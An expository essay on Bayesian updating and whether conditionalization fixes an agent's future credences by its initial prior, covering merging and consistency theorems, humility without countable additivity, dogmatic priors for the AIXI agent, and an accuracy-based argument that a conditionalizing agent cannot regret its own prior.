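# Whether updating rules fix an agent's future credences by its initial priors

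## Priors, updating and the question of regret

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how those degrees should change as evidence comes in. Its main rule, conditionalization, determines an agent's new opinions from its old ones and the evidence. (An agent is anything that holds opinions and may act on them, usually a person in this literature.) The rule leaves nothing to the agent's discretion, so all its later opinions seem to depend on its initial opinions and the evidence it has received since. This makes it hard for the agent to criticise its initial opinions. People often decide that they began with bad opinions, but if an agent's present opinions all come from its earlier ones by a fixed rule, it is not obvious what basis the agent could have for that judgement.

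### Credences and evidence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). For example, a doctor is seeing a patient who may have a certain disease. About one in a hundred patients of this kind has it, so the doctor's credence that this one does is 0.01. A test for the disease comes out positive for 90% of the people who have it and for 10% of those who don't. Before anyone runs the test, the doctor has a credence in each of the four combinations of having or not having the disease and testing positive or negative.

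| Possibility | Credence before the test | Credence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| Healthy, test positive | 0.099 | 0.917 |
| Ill, test negative | 0.001 | 0 |
| Healthy, test negative | 0.891 | 0 |

The credences in the middle column obey the axioms of probability. None is negative, and the four add up to 1 because exactly one of the possibilities is true. The credence in any broader proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities it covers, so the doctor's credence that the test will come out positive is 0.009 + 0.099, or 0.108. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians agree that an agent's opinions must obey these axioms to be coherent, that is, to fit together, but they disagree about whether coherence requires anything more.

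The doctor also has conditional credences, which are credences on a supposition. Her credence in a hypothesis H given evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero.

For illness given a positive result, this comes to 0.009 / 0.108, or about 0.083. She has this conditional credence before the test, and would have it even if the test never took place. Conditionalization is the further rule that when she learns E, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. John Earman's wording, which Rescorla (2016) quotes as representative, requires that the agent learn E for sure and that E be the strongest proposition the agent learns for sure. If the laboratory also mentions that it may have mixed up two samples, "the result was positive" is no longer all of her evidence, and 0.083 is no longer the right answer.

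The right-hand column of the table shows the result of applying the rule. The doctor sets the probability of every possibility that the test result rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1, which preserves their ratios. Among the possibilities with a positive result, health was eleven times as probable as illness beforehand, and it still is afterwards. The patient is therefore probably healthy even after a positive result, which surprises many people at first. In a thousand such patients, the test would flag nine of the ten who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not.

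A prior is the credence function an agent holds before receiving a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the one it holds after taking that evidence into account. Both terms are relative to the evidence, so the doctor's 0.083 is her posterior with respect to the first test and her prior with respect to a second. If the second test is also positive, and its errors are independent of the first test's, her credence rises to 0.45.

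An initial prior is the credence function an agent starts with, before any evidence at all. The doctor's 0.01 does not qualify, because she got it from medical statistics, which are evidence. She applied them to this patient because of other opinions, which also depended on earlier evidence and opinions. Tracing this chain back far enough leads to credences based on no evidence. It is doubtful that any human ever had such credences, and philosophers mean different things by an initial prior. Christopher Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* surveys several readings. On one, the function records the credences the agent actually began with. On another, it represents the agent's evidential standards, which determine what credences the agent adopts given any body of evidence, and the agent need never have held the credences in the function itself. Meacham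 calls such a function an "ur-prior" on any of these readings.

### What the prior settles

The determination thesis is the claim that the initial prior and the evidence received together settle every later credence. The disease example illustrates this on a small scale if we treat the credences before the first test as the initial prior. Suppose a second doctor agrees with the first about the test's reliability but begins with a credence of 0.10 that the patient is ill. Both doctors could write out in advance the credence they will have after any series of results.

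| Results so far | Doctor who began at 0.01 | Doctor who began at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One negative | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| One positive | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Two positive | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Three positive | 0.88 | 0.99 |

An agent's prior fixes the whole table, the function from possible evidence to credences. The evidence then determines which row applies, and neither doctor knows in advance which row that will be. Because the prior does not fix the evidence, it does not by itself fix what the agent will believe. After two positive results, one doctor thinks illness slightly less likely than not and the other is fairly sure of it, and this difference comes entirely from their priors.

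The thesis requires that the prior include credences in the evidence and in its combinations with the hypotheses, because the formula uses these to calculate the new credences. The evidence must also have had a credence above zero, and the agent must change its credences only by conditionalization, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the standard norm. In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Hanti Lin (2025) calls it the "default" Bayesian view that prior credences already determine what the posteriors should be, so posteriors need no further norms of their own. Lin rejects this view, chiefly because coherence does not require an agent to start with a credence in every relevant proposition. An agent with gaps in its prior still has to form new credences, but conditionalization governs only the revision of existing ones.

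The thesis is also about what an agent's credences ought to be if it follows the rule. A doctor who makes an arithmetic mistake when updating will end up with credences that were not fixed by her priors.

Conditionalization is a joint constraint on priors and posteriors, so a restriction on either restricts the other. Lin compares it to a seesaw. It does not imply that the prior causes the posterior. If a doctor reports a credence of 0.45 after two positive results and accepts the test's error rates, anyone can calculate that she must have begun at 0.01. The statistician Stephen Senn wrote that updating has no greater claim as inference than "downdating", the calculation of a prior from a posterior, and *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015) takes this passage as its starting point. So the formula allows a doctor who finds 0.45 absurd either to accept it because it follows from her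 prior, or to take its absurdity as a reason to think that the prior was wrong.

### Three kinds of regret

The regret claim is that an agent never really has the choice to reject her prior. To reject it she would have to judge it using her current credences, which are the ones the prior prescribes for the evidence she has received. Her prior therefore already determines any verdict she reaches about it, and she never has a standpoint from which to reject it. This argument has a gap near the end. The determination thesis implies that she is in effect judging the prior by its own standards, but a further argument is needed to show that her verdict must be favourable, since a set of standards might fail to meet itself.

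How much the claim covers depends on what regret is, and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to run together.

An agent has hindsight regret when she judges, with more evidence, that her earlier credences were far from the truth. For example, when a biopsy establishes that the patient has the disease, the doctor sees that her original credence of 0.01 was almost as inaccurate as possible.

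An agent has regret of standards when she judges that her prior was the wrong way to respond to the evidence she has received. The doctor reconsiders the two positive results and concludes that 0.45 was the wrong credence to draw from them, because her prior should have been higher.

An agent has practical regret about a prior when they judge that having it led to worse outcomes, however accurate it was. For example, a man is nearly certain that he does not have a particular disease, and he is right. His confidence leads him to skip an appointment at which the clinic would have found something else wrong, so he later wishes he had been less confident.

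Hindsight regret poses no difficulty for a conditionalizing agent. The rule produces it whenever the agent learns something it had thought improbable, and the agent need not criticize its prior. The doctor can admit that 0.01 was far from the truth and still maintain that it was the right credence given what she knew. Practical regret is a judgement about consequences, and even an accurate credence can have bad consequences. The regret claim is most interesting when it concerns regret of standards, because the agent is then supposed to find fault with the way it reasoned from its evidence, and the rule holds that way of reasoning constant.

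### Which priors are allowed, and whether they can change

Whether there is any fault to find depends partly on which priors are permissible, and Bayesians have long disagreed about this. Subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, permit every coherent prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has observed a hundred ravens, all of them black. Depending on which coherent prior she started with, these observations may raise her confidence that the next raven will be black, leave it unchanged or even lower it.

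Objective Bayesians allow only some coherent priors, usually those that are unbiased in some sense. Their best-known proposal is the principle of indifference, which requires equal credences in any two propositions that the agent's evidence supports equally, as with the six faces of an unfamiliar die. But the principle can seem to give different answers depending on which quantity the agent considers. An agent might know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If she spreads her credence evenly over lengths, she gives credence 1/3 to the side being at most 2 centimetres. If she spreads it evenly over areas, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, she gives the same proposition credence 1/5. Objective Bayesians have proposed ways of choosing between such answers, and many of them do not insist that each body of evidence permits only one.

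For a subjective Bayesian, an agent with a coherent prior broke no rule by starting with it, so it is unclear what the agent could be right about in regretting its standards. For an objective Bayesian, the agent may have started with the wrong prior, but it is unclear how it could move to the right one, since conditionalization does not permit a change of credence without new evidence.

Lin describes an argument against the objective view that is based on this difficulty, which he calls "Stuck with Your Prior". Suppose an agent's prior is coherent but violates some further norm, such as one that calls for an even spread. If the agent corrects the prior on the spot, it violates conditionalization. On this argument, the further norm therefore can't be genuine. Lin replies that the same reasoning would eliminate every norm that coherence and conditionalization do not already entail, including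 several that subjective Bayesians accept. He adds that the argument depends on an unsupported assumption that conditionalization should take priority whenever it conflicts with another norm.

The answer depends on whether an agent's evidential standards stay fixed. As Isaac Levi (2005) makes clear in *Degrees of Belief*, this question is separate from the dispute between subjective and objective Bayesians. Levi describes an agent's credences as determined jointly by what the agent fully believes and by its evidential standards, which he calls its "confirmational commitment". Keynes, Jeffreys and Carnap, among others, hoped that logic would supply one commitment for everybody. Subjectivists gave up that hope but tended to assume that each agent adopts its own commitment and keeps it permanently, a policy Levi calls confirmational tenacity. On both views, an agent's credences change only when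 its evidence does.

Meacham describes a case in which two theories fit all the available evidence, but one is simpler and the other unifies more. A scientist who used to care most about unification comes to think simplicity matters more, and she shifts some confidence to the simpler theory. She has received no new evidence, so conditionalization forbids the shift. Meacham grants that changes of credence without new evidence are usually irrational, but thinks one might well make an exception for a change like this.

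The doctor could find herself in a similar position. After two positive results her credence is 0.45. She then decides, without having learned anything new about the patient or the test, that she should have begun at 0.10, and she moves to 0.90. This is a mistake if her prior is fixed, but it can be legitimate if her prior expresses a standard that she may revise for good reason. In that case, her credence of 0.90 depends on the revision as well as on her initial prior and the evidence. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi (2002) argues that an agent should be able to regret a prior. He states that, given a commitment that conforms to conditionalization at any one time, credences follow the rule over time if and only if the same commitment remains in force before and after the evidence arrives.

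## How conditionalization carries the prior forward

If an agent keeps the same evidential standards, its initial prior enters into every later credence in the same way, no matter how many updates it makes. More evidence can reduce the prior's influence, but the size of the reduction depends on the prior itself.

### Successive updates

Suppose the doctor learns E1 and later learns E2. After the first update she has a new credence function, P1, where P1(X) = P(X and E1) / P(E1) for every proposition X. When E2 arrives she conditionalizes P1 on it:

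P1(H | E2) = P1(H and E2) / P1(E2)

Writing out P1 in terms of P puts a P(E1) under both the numerator and the denominator. The two cancel, which leaves

P1(H | E2) = P(H and E1 and E2) / P(E1 and E2).

The right-hand side is the doctor's initial credence in H given both pieces of evidence. She would reach the same credence if she forgot P1, went back to her initial prior and updated once on everything she had learned. The same reasoning applies to any number of pieces of evidence. Their order makes no difference either, because "E1 and E2" is the same proposition as "E2 and E1". In the disease example, one positive and one negative result return each doctor to her starting credence, whichever result comes first.

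Order can still matter if it is informative. If the laboratory phones through its alarming results and posts the rest, the doctor learns something from how a result arrives, and her evidence has to include that. The propositions must also keep their truth values. "The patient has a fever" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, so the doctor needs dated versions, or she will end up conditionalizing on a contradiction. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, point out that Bayesian updating relies on this assumption. They also show that two well-known theories of belief change without numerical probabilities amount to conditioning on an initial ranking of possibilities by plausibility, so non-numerical beliefs can also depend on a starting point.

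### The odds form

The prior's contribution is easiest to see in terms of odds. The odds on H are P(H) / P(not H), so a credence of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 1:99. If we divide the formula for the new credence in H by the formula for the new credence in not-H, P(E) cancels:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. A positive result in the disease example has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. To update, the agent multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratio.

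If two agents start with odds of 1:1 and 1:99 on the same hypothesis, receive the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio, conditionalization multiplies both agents' odds by that ratio. The first agent's odds therefore remain 99 times the second's.

| Likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far | Agent who began at 1:1 | Agent who began at 1:99 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
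| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

In every row the first agent's odds are 99 times the second's, and no shared evidence will change that factor. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 widens the difference between their credences, even though both agents take it to favour the hypothesis. With stronger evidence, both credences approach 1 and the difference almost vanishes. But even in the last row, the second agent's credence that the hypothesis is false is about 99 times the first's, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure against its being false.

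The two agents may disagree about the likelihood ratio. For a hypothesis such as "the patient is ill", the test's known error rates determine the ratio. But "this coin is biased" covers many possible biases, so the probability of ten heads in a row on that hypothesis depends on how the agent has spread its credence over them. This spread is also part of the prior, so agents with different priors can disagree about how strongly the evidence counts, and even about whether it counts for or against the hypothesis.

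### Credences that never move

An agent that starts with a credence of 0 in H keeps it for ever. The credence in "H and E" cannot exceed the credence in H, so the numerator of the formula is 0 whatever E may be. A credence of 1 is equally permanent, because it means a credence of 0 in the negation. Conditionalization also creates new certainties of this kind. Once the doctor has learned that the result was positive, her credence that it was positive is 1, and she can never come to doubt it by the same rule. (Other rules, for uncertain evidence, avoid this.)

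*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives an example in which the truth has a credence of 0. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the agent is sure that it favours either heads or tails by a certain amount, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 1/2. If the supposed bias is two to one, the agent's odds on the heads-biased hypothesis double with every head and halve with every tail. The odds therefore depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which wanders without settling. When heads are ten ahead, the agent is 99.9% confident that the coin favours heads. At some later time tails will be ten ahead, and it will be just as confident that the coin favours tails. These swings continue for ever, while the agent's credence that the coin is fair stays at 0.

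One response is Regularity, a rule that forbids a credence of 0 in anything that could be true. Lin argues that it is either too strong or too weak. If credences must be ordinary numbers, it is too strong, because it forbids spreading credence evenly over all the possible biases of a coin between 0 and 1. This is among the most common priors in statistics, and it gives each exact bias a credence of 0 because there are infinitely many of them. These zeros do no harm, because every interval around the true bias has a positive credence, and the agent's credence can gather in smaller and smaller intervals as the tosses accumulate. If we allow infinitesimal credences, which are greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number, Regularity is too weak. An agent could satisfy it by giving an infinitesimal credence to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, and with some priors that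 credence would remain infinitesimal after any finite number of black ravens.

### Gaps in the prior

The determination thesis needs a prior without gaps, but Lin denies that coherence requires one. On his preferred version of the probability norm, it must be possible to extend an agent's credences to a full probability function, but the agent need not already have the additional credences.

For example, suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.01 that a patient is ill and 0.108 that the patient's test will be positive, but has no opinion about how the two are related. Her credence in "ill and positive" could coherently be anything from 0 to 0.01, so her credence in illness after a positive result could be anything from 0 to about 0.093. Conditionalization doesn't determine which value in that range she should adopt.

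In Lin's example, a scientist studying ravens starts with only one opinion, which is that if any raven is not black, someone who kept looking would eventually find it. That opinion does not settle how confident she should be that all ravens are black, so she still has to choose a credence.

### When opinions merge

If the prior is complete, the question is how far evidence can remove its influence. The classic result is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, state it for two agents who watch the same endless sequence of zeros and ones. Call their credence functions P and Q. The theorem has two assumptions:

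- P and Q are countably additive. This means that the credence in an infinite list of incompatible possibilities, taken together, equals the sum of the credences in each.
- Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. This means that Q assigns 0 to every event to which P assigns 0.

Given these assumptions, the largest difference between the two agents' updated credences across all events shrinks towards zero with Q-probability 1 as the observations accumulate. This includes events about the whole infinite future, such as the long-run proportion of ones.

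Pomatto and colleagues explain that the theorem is about consensus if Q is another person's opinion, and about accuracy if Q is the process that generates the data. In the second case, the agent with prior P will eventually predict almost as well as someone who knows the process. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) presents such results as an answer to the complaint that Bayesians leave the choice of prior largely open, on the ground that agreement between people is arguably the best available substitute for objectivity.

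The constant factor of 99 in the odds example is compatible with merging. The evidence never removes the factor, but the factor makes less and less difference to the credences as the likelihood ratio grows without limit.

Absolute continuity is a demanding condition, and Pomatto and colleagues show that merging essentially requires it. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, and therefore that the long-run proportion of heads will be exactly one half. Another agent spreads her credence evenly over all possible biases. She gives a proportion of exactly one half a credence of 0, because it is a single point in a continuous range. No number of tosses changes either opinion, so they will always disagree as much as possible about the long-run proportion. If the coin is fair, they will still come to agree closely about the next toss, so how much of their original disagreement survives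 depends on the question.

The theorem also puts no upper limit on how much evidence agents need before their credences merge. If an agent starts with a credence of one in a trillion in a hypothesis, evidence that favors it by a likelihood ratio of a million raises that credence to only about one in a million. For any finite amount of shared evidence, some priors meet the conditions for merging and still leave two agents with very different credences.

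### When posteriors miss the truth

Merging requires the agent's prior to be suitably related to the truth, so the question is which priors lead to the truth whatever it happens to be. Statisticians call a prior consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the agent's credence becomes ever more concentrated around it with probability 1. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) review what is known. For a coin, a die or anything else with finitely many outcomes, a prior is consistent at every hypothesis if it gives some credence to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis.

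With infinitely many possible outcomes, positive credence in every neighbourhood of the true distribution no longer guarantees that the posterior converges on it. Suppose each observation is a positive whole number, and the agent wants to know how probable each number is. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that meets this condition when the true distribution is a geometric one, such as the distribution of the number of coin tosses it takes to get a first head. The posterior nevertheless converges on a different geometric distribution, so an agent with this prior grows more and more certain of a wrong answer even though the evidence is good.

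This is possible because a neighbourhood of the truth, in the relevant sense, constrains the probabilities of only finitely many numbers. The credence inside it can belong to distributions that are nearly right about the common numbers and badly wrong about the rare ones. As rare numbers turn up, the evidence counts heavily against all of these distributions, and most of the credence can shift to a false distribution that fits the rare numbers better. Freedman later proved that, in a topological sense of "most", most combinations of a prior and a true distribution are inconsistent.

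Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior, so the two examined priors that practising Bayesians had recommended. One was for estimating an unknown quantity from measurements whose random errors have an unknown distribution. For some symmetrical error distributions, the Bayesian estimate settles near a wrong value about half the time, and the rest of the time near the value equally far on the other side of the true one. The ordinary average of the measurements would have settled near the true value.

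In the whole-number case, an agent can avoid this problem by building its prior through "stick-breaking". It breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1 to serve as the probability of the number 1, then a random fraction off the remainder for the number 2, and so on. With mild restrictions on the fractions, the resulting prior is consistent everywhere. It remains so even if the agent holds whatever opinions it likes about the first thousand numbers and uses stick-breaking only for the rest. Two agents could therefore have identical priors about every outcome they had thought hard about, yet one could converge on the truth and the other on a falsehood.

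### Certainty of success

Bayesian agents do not expect their priors to be inconsistent. By Joseph Doob's 1948 theorem, which Diaconis and Freedman also describe, an agent's prior assigns credence 0 to the set of hypotheses at which it is inconsistent. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) objects that this makes a kind of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

Belot's main example is an agent who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is periodic. Every finite string is the beginning of some periodic sequences and some non-periodic ones. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen, some continuation would take its credence in periodicity to at least 1/2 and another would take it below 1/2. For any such prior, he constructs a sequence that makes the agent change its mind infinitely often, by alternating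 between digits that make it think periodicity probable and digits that make it think periodicity improbable.

For every open-minded prior, sequences on which the agent never stops changing its mind are typical in a topological sense, yet the agent is certain that it will not encounter one. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if, whatever the agent has seen so far, further digits could rule out the whole set. A set is "small" if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is typical if the sequences that lack it form a small set. Belot grants that non-Bayesian methods also fail on these sequences, but he objects that a Bayesian is not allowed to admit any chance of failure.

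How much force this has depends on whether topological typicality should guide anyone's expectations. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* notes that the sequences in which the proportion of ones tends to one half form a small set in the topological sense, though a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Someone who expected typical sequences in Belot's sense would therefore have to expect fair coins to violate the law of large numbers. Zaffora Blando also shows that convergence to the truth is typical for questions that finitely many observations can settle and for several classes of questions close to these, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not. Failures in forecasting may be harder to excuse. According to Belot's *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), every Bayesian forecaster is certain that its forecasts will match the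 observed frequencies in the long run, but each one typically fails to match them.

Another reply is to give up countable additivity, as Elga does in *Bayesian Humility* (2016). The raven case shows how this makes room for humility. Suppose the scientist has a credence of 0.1 that all ravens are black. Her credences that the first non-black raven will be the first she sees, the second, the third and so on are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, halving each time, which add up to 0.4. Her credence that some raven is not black must be 0.9, so 0.5 of it is not attached to any particular place in the sequence. After n black ravens, her credence that all are black is

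0.1 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 1/2ⁿ),

which rises towards 1/6 and never passes it. If all ravens are black, she will never come to believe it. She can calculate this in advance, so she gives a probability of 0.1 to failing to reach the truth.

Her humility has a drawback, since she is humble only because her credences really would fail her. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) makes a stronger version of this objection to Elga and to a similar proposal by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. It argues that the modest credences they recommend permit an agent to converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

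Mathematicians are still working out which guarantees survive without countable additivity. In 2021, Nielsen published a theorem giving two conditions as necessary and sufficient for posteriors to converge uniformly outside a set of arbitrarily small probability. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) refute it in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*. They construct a prior that meets both conditions and whose posteriors converge with probability 1, but not in this stronger way. Dropping countable additivity therefore removes the general guarantee of the stronger convergence, though they also prove that some other priors that lack countable additivity achieve it.

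### Choosing a prior by its posteriors

On Lin's view, the raven scientist should judge a prior by the posteriors it would lead to. If a prior would leave her credence at 1/6 after a million black ravens, she has a good reason not to adopt it. Norms of this kind, which he calls "forward-looking", apply directly to posteriors, and conditionalization turns them into restrictions on priors.

A weak norm of this kind, from the philosopher Abner Shimony, requires that, for each hypothesis under consideration, some possible evidence would raise its credence above 1/2. The scientist's prior violates it. Lin also defends a stronger norm, on which her credence in the true answer should tend to 1 in every possibility she takes seriously. Let p be her prior credence that all ravens are black, and let pₖ be her prior credence that the kth raven is the first non-black one. After n black ravens, her credence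 that all are black is p / (1 − p₁ − ... − pₙ). This tends to 1 only if p and all the pₖ add up to 1. Countable additivity for this problem therefore follows from the demand for convergence, whereas Blackwell and Dubins had to assume it.

Lin answers the familiar objection that convergence is irrelevant because nobody lives to see the long run by saying that the norm is a judgement about a hypothetical case. It seems clear that someone who had seen an enormous number of ravens, all of them black, should be confident that all ravens are black. Conditionalization connects that case to the present because the same prior, combined with the evidence, must determine the agent's credences in both.

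Convergence norms exclude some priors, but they allow many that differ greatly on any evidence the scientist is likely to have. For example, she satisfies the stronger norm if she starts with a credence of one in a trillion that all ravens are black and divides the rest among hypotheses about which raven is the first non-black one, giving each hypothesis half the credence of the one before. After she sees ten black ravens, her credence that all ravens are black is still only about one in a billion.

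Lin believes they can do more in harder problems, such as fitting a curve of unknown shape to data. He cites a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman that, given some natural assumptions, convergence requires prior credences to fall very steeply as the models become more complex, which is a form of Ockham's razor. How widely this requirement applies seems to depend on the details. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998), Diaconis and Freedman consider a problem with yes-or-no predictors. If the prior within each model is a standard normal distribution, the estimates are consistent for every function as long as infinitely many models have positive weight. If the prior within each model is flat, the estimates are usually inconsistent. Consistency in that problem therefore depends on how the agent spreads its credence within each model.

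### Agents that choose their evidence

All of these results concern agents that only observe. An agent that acts also affects what it will observe, and it chooses its actions partly based on its prior. Its prior therefore influences both which evidence it receives and how it interprets that evidence.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly the choice of prior can affect AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives a positive weight to every computable environment, updates by conditionalization and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. When the task is only to predict a computable sequence, the prior roughly washes out, since changing the universal prior changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that no such result holds for AIXI, even though it rules out no computable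 environment.

Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior from any computable policy (a computable rule for choosing actions) and any universal prior. They define an environment that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". The dogmatic prior mixes this environment with the original prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number.

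Suppose ε is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent's credence in the hell environment is then about 0.99. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 at every step and this credence never changes. If the agent departs from the policy, its expected reward is at most 0.0099, even if its expected reward under the original prior is the maximum of 1. It will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it, so an agent receiving 0.02 would never try an alternative that would actually give it 1.

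The result holds even when the original prior is not treated as an environment. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes departures from the policy and giving the copy much more weight.

Leike and Hutter consider an agent that predicts binary digits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. A policy that gets every third digit right earns 1/3 on average. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI follows it indefinitely and does worse than random guessing, which earns 1/2. The problem disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the threat of losing all later rewards then has no effect. Bayesian agents also eventually learn to act optimally in a class of environments where no action has permanent consequences, provided that they look ever further ahead.

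AIXI's predictions can be excellent throughout. Its beliefs about the rewards of its own policy converge to the truth because it observes the results of following that policy, but it learns nothing about the alternatives. Even in hindsight, it does not regret its fear of hell, since only actions it never takes could produce evidence that the fear is unfounded.

Leike and Hutter discuss making an agent explore more than its own expected rewards would justify. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this. Whichever universal prior it starts with, its average performance approaches the best achievable from the situations it gets into. But exploring may lead it into a trap where even the best achievable reward is very low, and it has to take actions that, by its own credences, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

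## Why a conditionalizing agent finds no fault with its own prior

The regret claim still needs an argument that an agent judging its prior by the prior's own standards must approve of it. One argument is that, on the usual measures of accuracy, an agent with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any other particular set. A conditionalizing agent therefore can't expect that a different prior would have given it more accurate credences on the same evidence.

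### Measuring inaccuracy

The best-known measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is the squared distance between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of x therefore scores (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false, and lower scores are better. If it rains, someone whose credence in rain was 0.9 scores 0.01, and someone whose credence was 0.2 scores 0.64.

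An agent who doesn't yet know whether the proposition is true can still work out what inaccuracy to expect from any credence x. It weights the two possible scores by its own credence p:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2px + x², which we can rewrite as

p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The first term does not depend on x, and the second is zero if x equals p and positive otherwise. So the agent expects its own credence to have an inaccuracy of p(1 − p), and it expects any other credence x to be more inaccurate by (x − p)². The score for a credence function is the sum of its scores for the separate propositions, so the agent expects any other credence function to be more inaccurate than its own.

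A score is strictly proper if every agent with coherent credences expects them to do better, by that score, than any other credences. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) call such credences "smug" in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. Some natural-looking measures are not strictly proper. If we measure inaccuracy by unsquared distance from the truth, an agent with a credence of 0.8 expects an inaccuracy of 0.32 from its own credence and only 0.2 from a credence of 1, so it would rather be certain.

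### The no-regret argument

Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.3 that there is water under a field. She can pay for a survey, which she thinks has a one in three chance of coming out positive. Her credence in water is 0.8 given a positive result and 0.05 given a negative one. The survey comes out positive, and she raises her credence in water to 0.8.

She now expects her credence of 0.8 to have an inaccuracy of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and her old credence of 0.3 to have an inaccuracy of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, so she has hindsight regret.

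But the farmer held the 0.3 before she saw the survey. To find out whether her prior made her respond wrongly to it, she has to compare the credences that different priors would have led to after the same positive result. Suppose three neighbours agree with her about the survey's reliability, so that a positive result multiplies everybody's odds by about 9.3, but they start with different credences in water. She uses her present credence of 0.8 to calculate the expected inaccuracy of each resulting credence.

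| Starting credence | Its expected inaccuracy | Credence after the survey | Its expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 (the farmer) | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

The neighbour who started at 0.8 does best in the second column, and the farmer does best in the last. She may well wish she had been at 0.8 all along, but she does not wish she had started at 0.8 and then conditionalized on the survey. In her view, that neighbour has ended up overconfident, as if he had counted the survey twice.

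The general argument goes as follows:

1. The agent started with a prior P and conditionalized on all its evidence E, so its present credences are P(· | E).
2. If it had started with another prior Q and conditionalized on the same evidence, its credences would now be Q(· | E).
3. By a strictly proper score, the agent expects its present credences to be more accurate than any others.
4. So if Q(· | E) differs from P(· | E), the agent expects Q to have been a worse way of responding to E. If they are the same, the two priors tie.

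The agent therefore does not regret its standards, at least when it judges standards by expected accuracy. It can still consider other priors equally good. For example, the farmer finds no fault with someone who started at 0.5 but trusted the survey less, so that a positive result only quadrupled the odds, because that person also arrived at 0.8.

Outside advice does not change this. If a hydrologist tells the farmer that 0.3 was too low for this kind of land, she conditionalizes on that new evidence and may end up well above 0.8, but the same argument then applies to her new credences.

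### Planning before the evidence arrives

The same reasoning applies before the evidence arrives. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, consider an agent that is about to learn which one of several incompatible propositions is true. The agent chooses a plan that assigns a credence function to each piece of evidence it might receive. They prove that, if accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, the agent expects conditionalization to be the most accurate plan.

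The proof splits the plan's expected inaccuracy into one part for each possible piece of evidence. The part for E is P(E) times the inaccuracy the agent expects, supposing E, from the credences it plans to adopt in response to E. Each part is smallest when those credences are P(· | E), so a plan that conditionalizes in every case has the smallest total.

Before the survey, the farmer expects an inaccuracy of 1/3 × 0.16 + 2/3 × 0.0475, or 0.085, if she conditionalizes. If she ignores the survey and keeps her credence at 0.3, she expects 0.21. If she plans to move only to 0.6 after a positive result and to conditionalize after a negative one, she expects 0.098.

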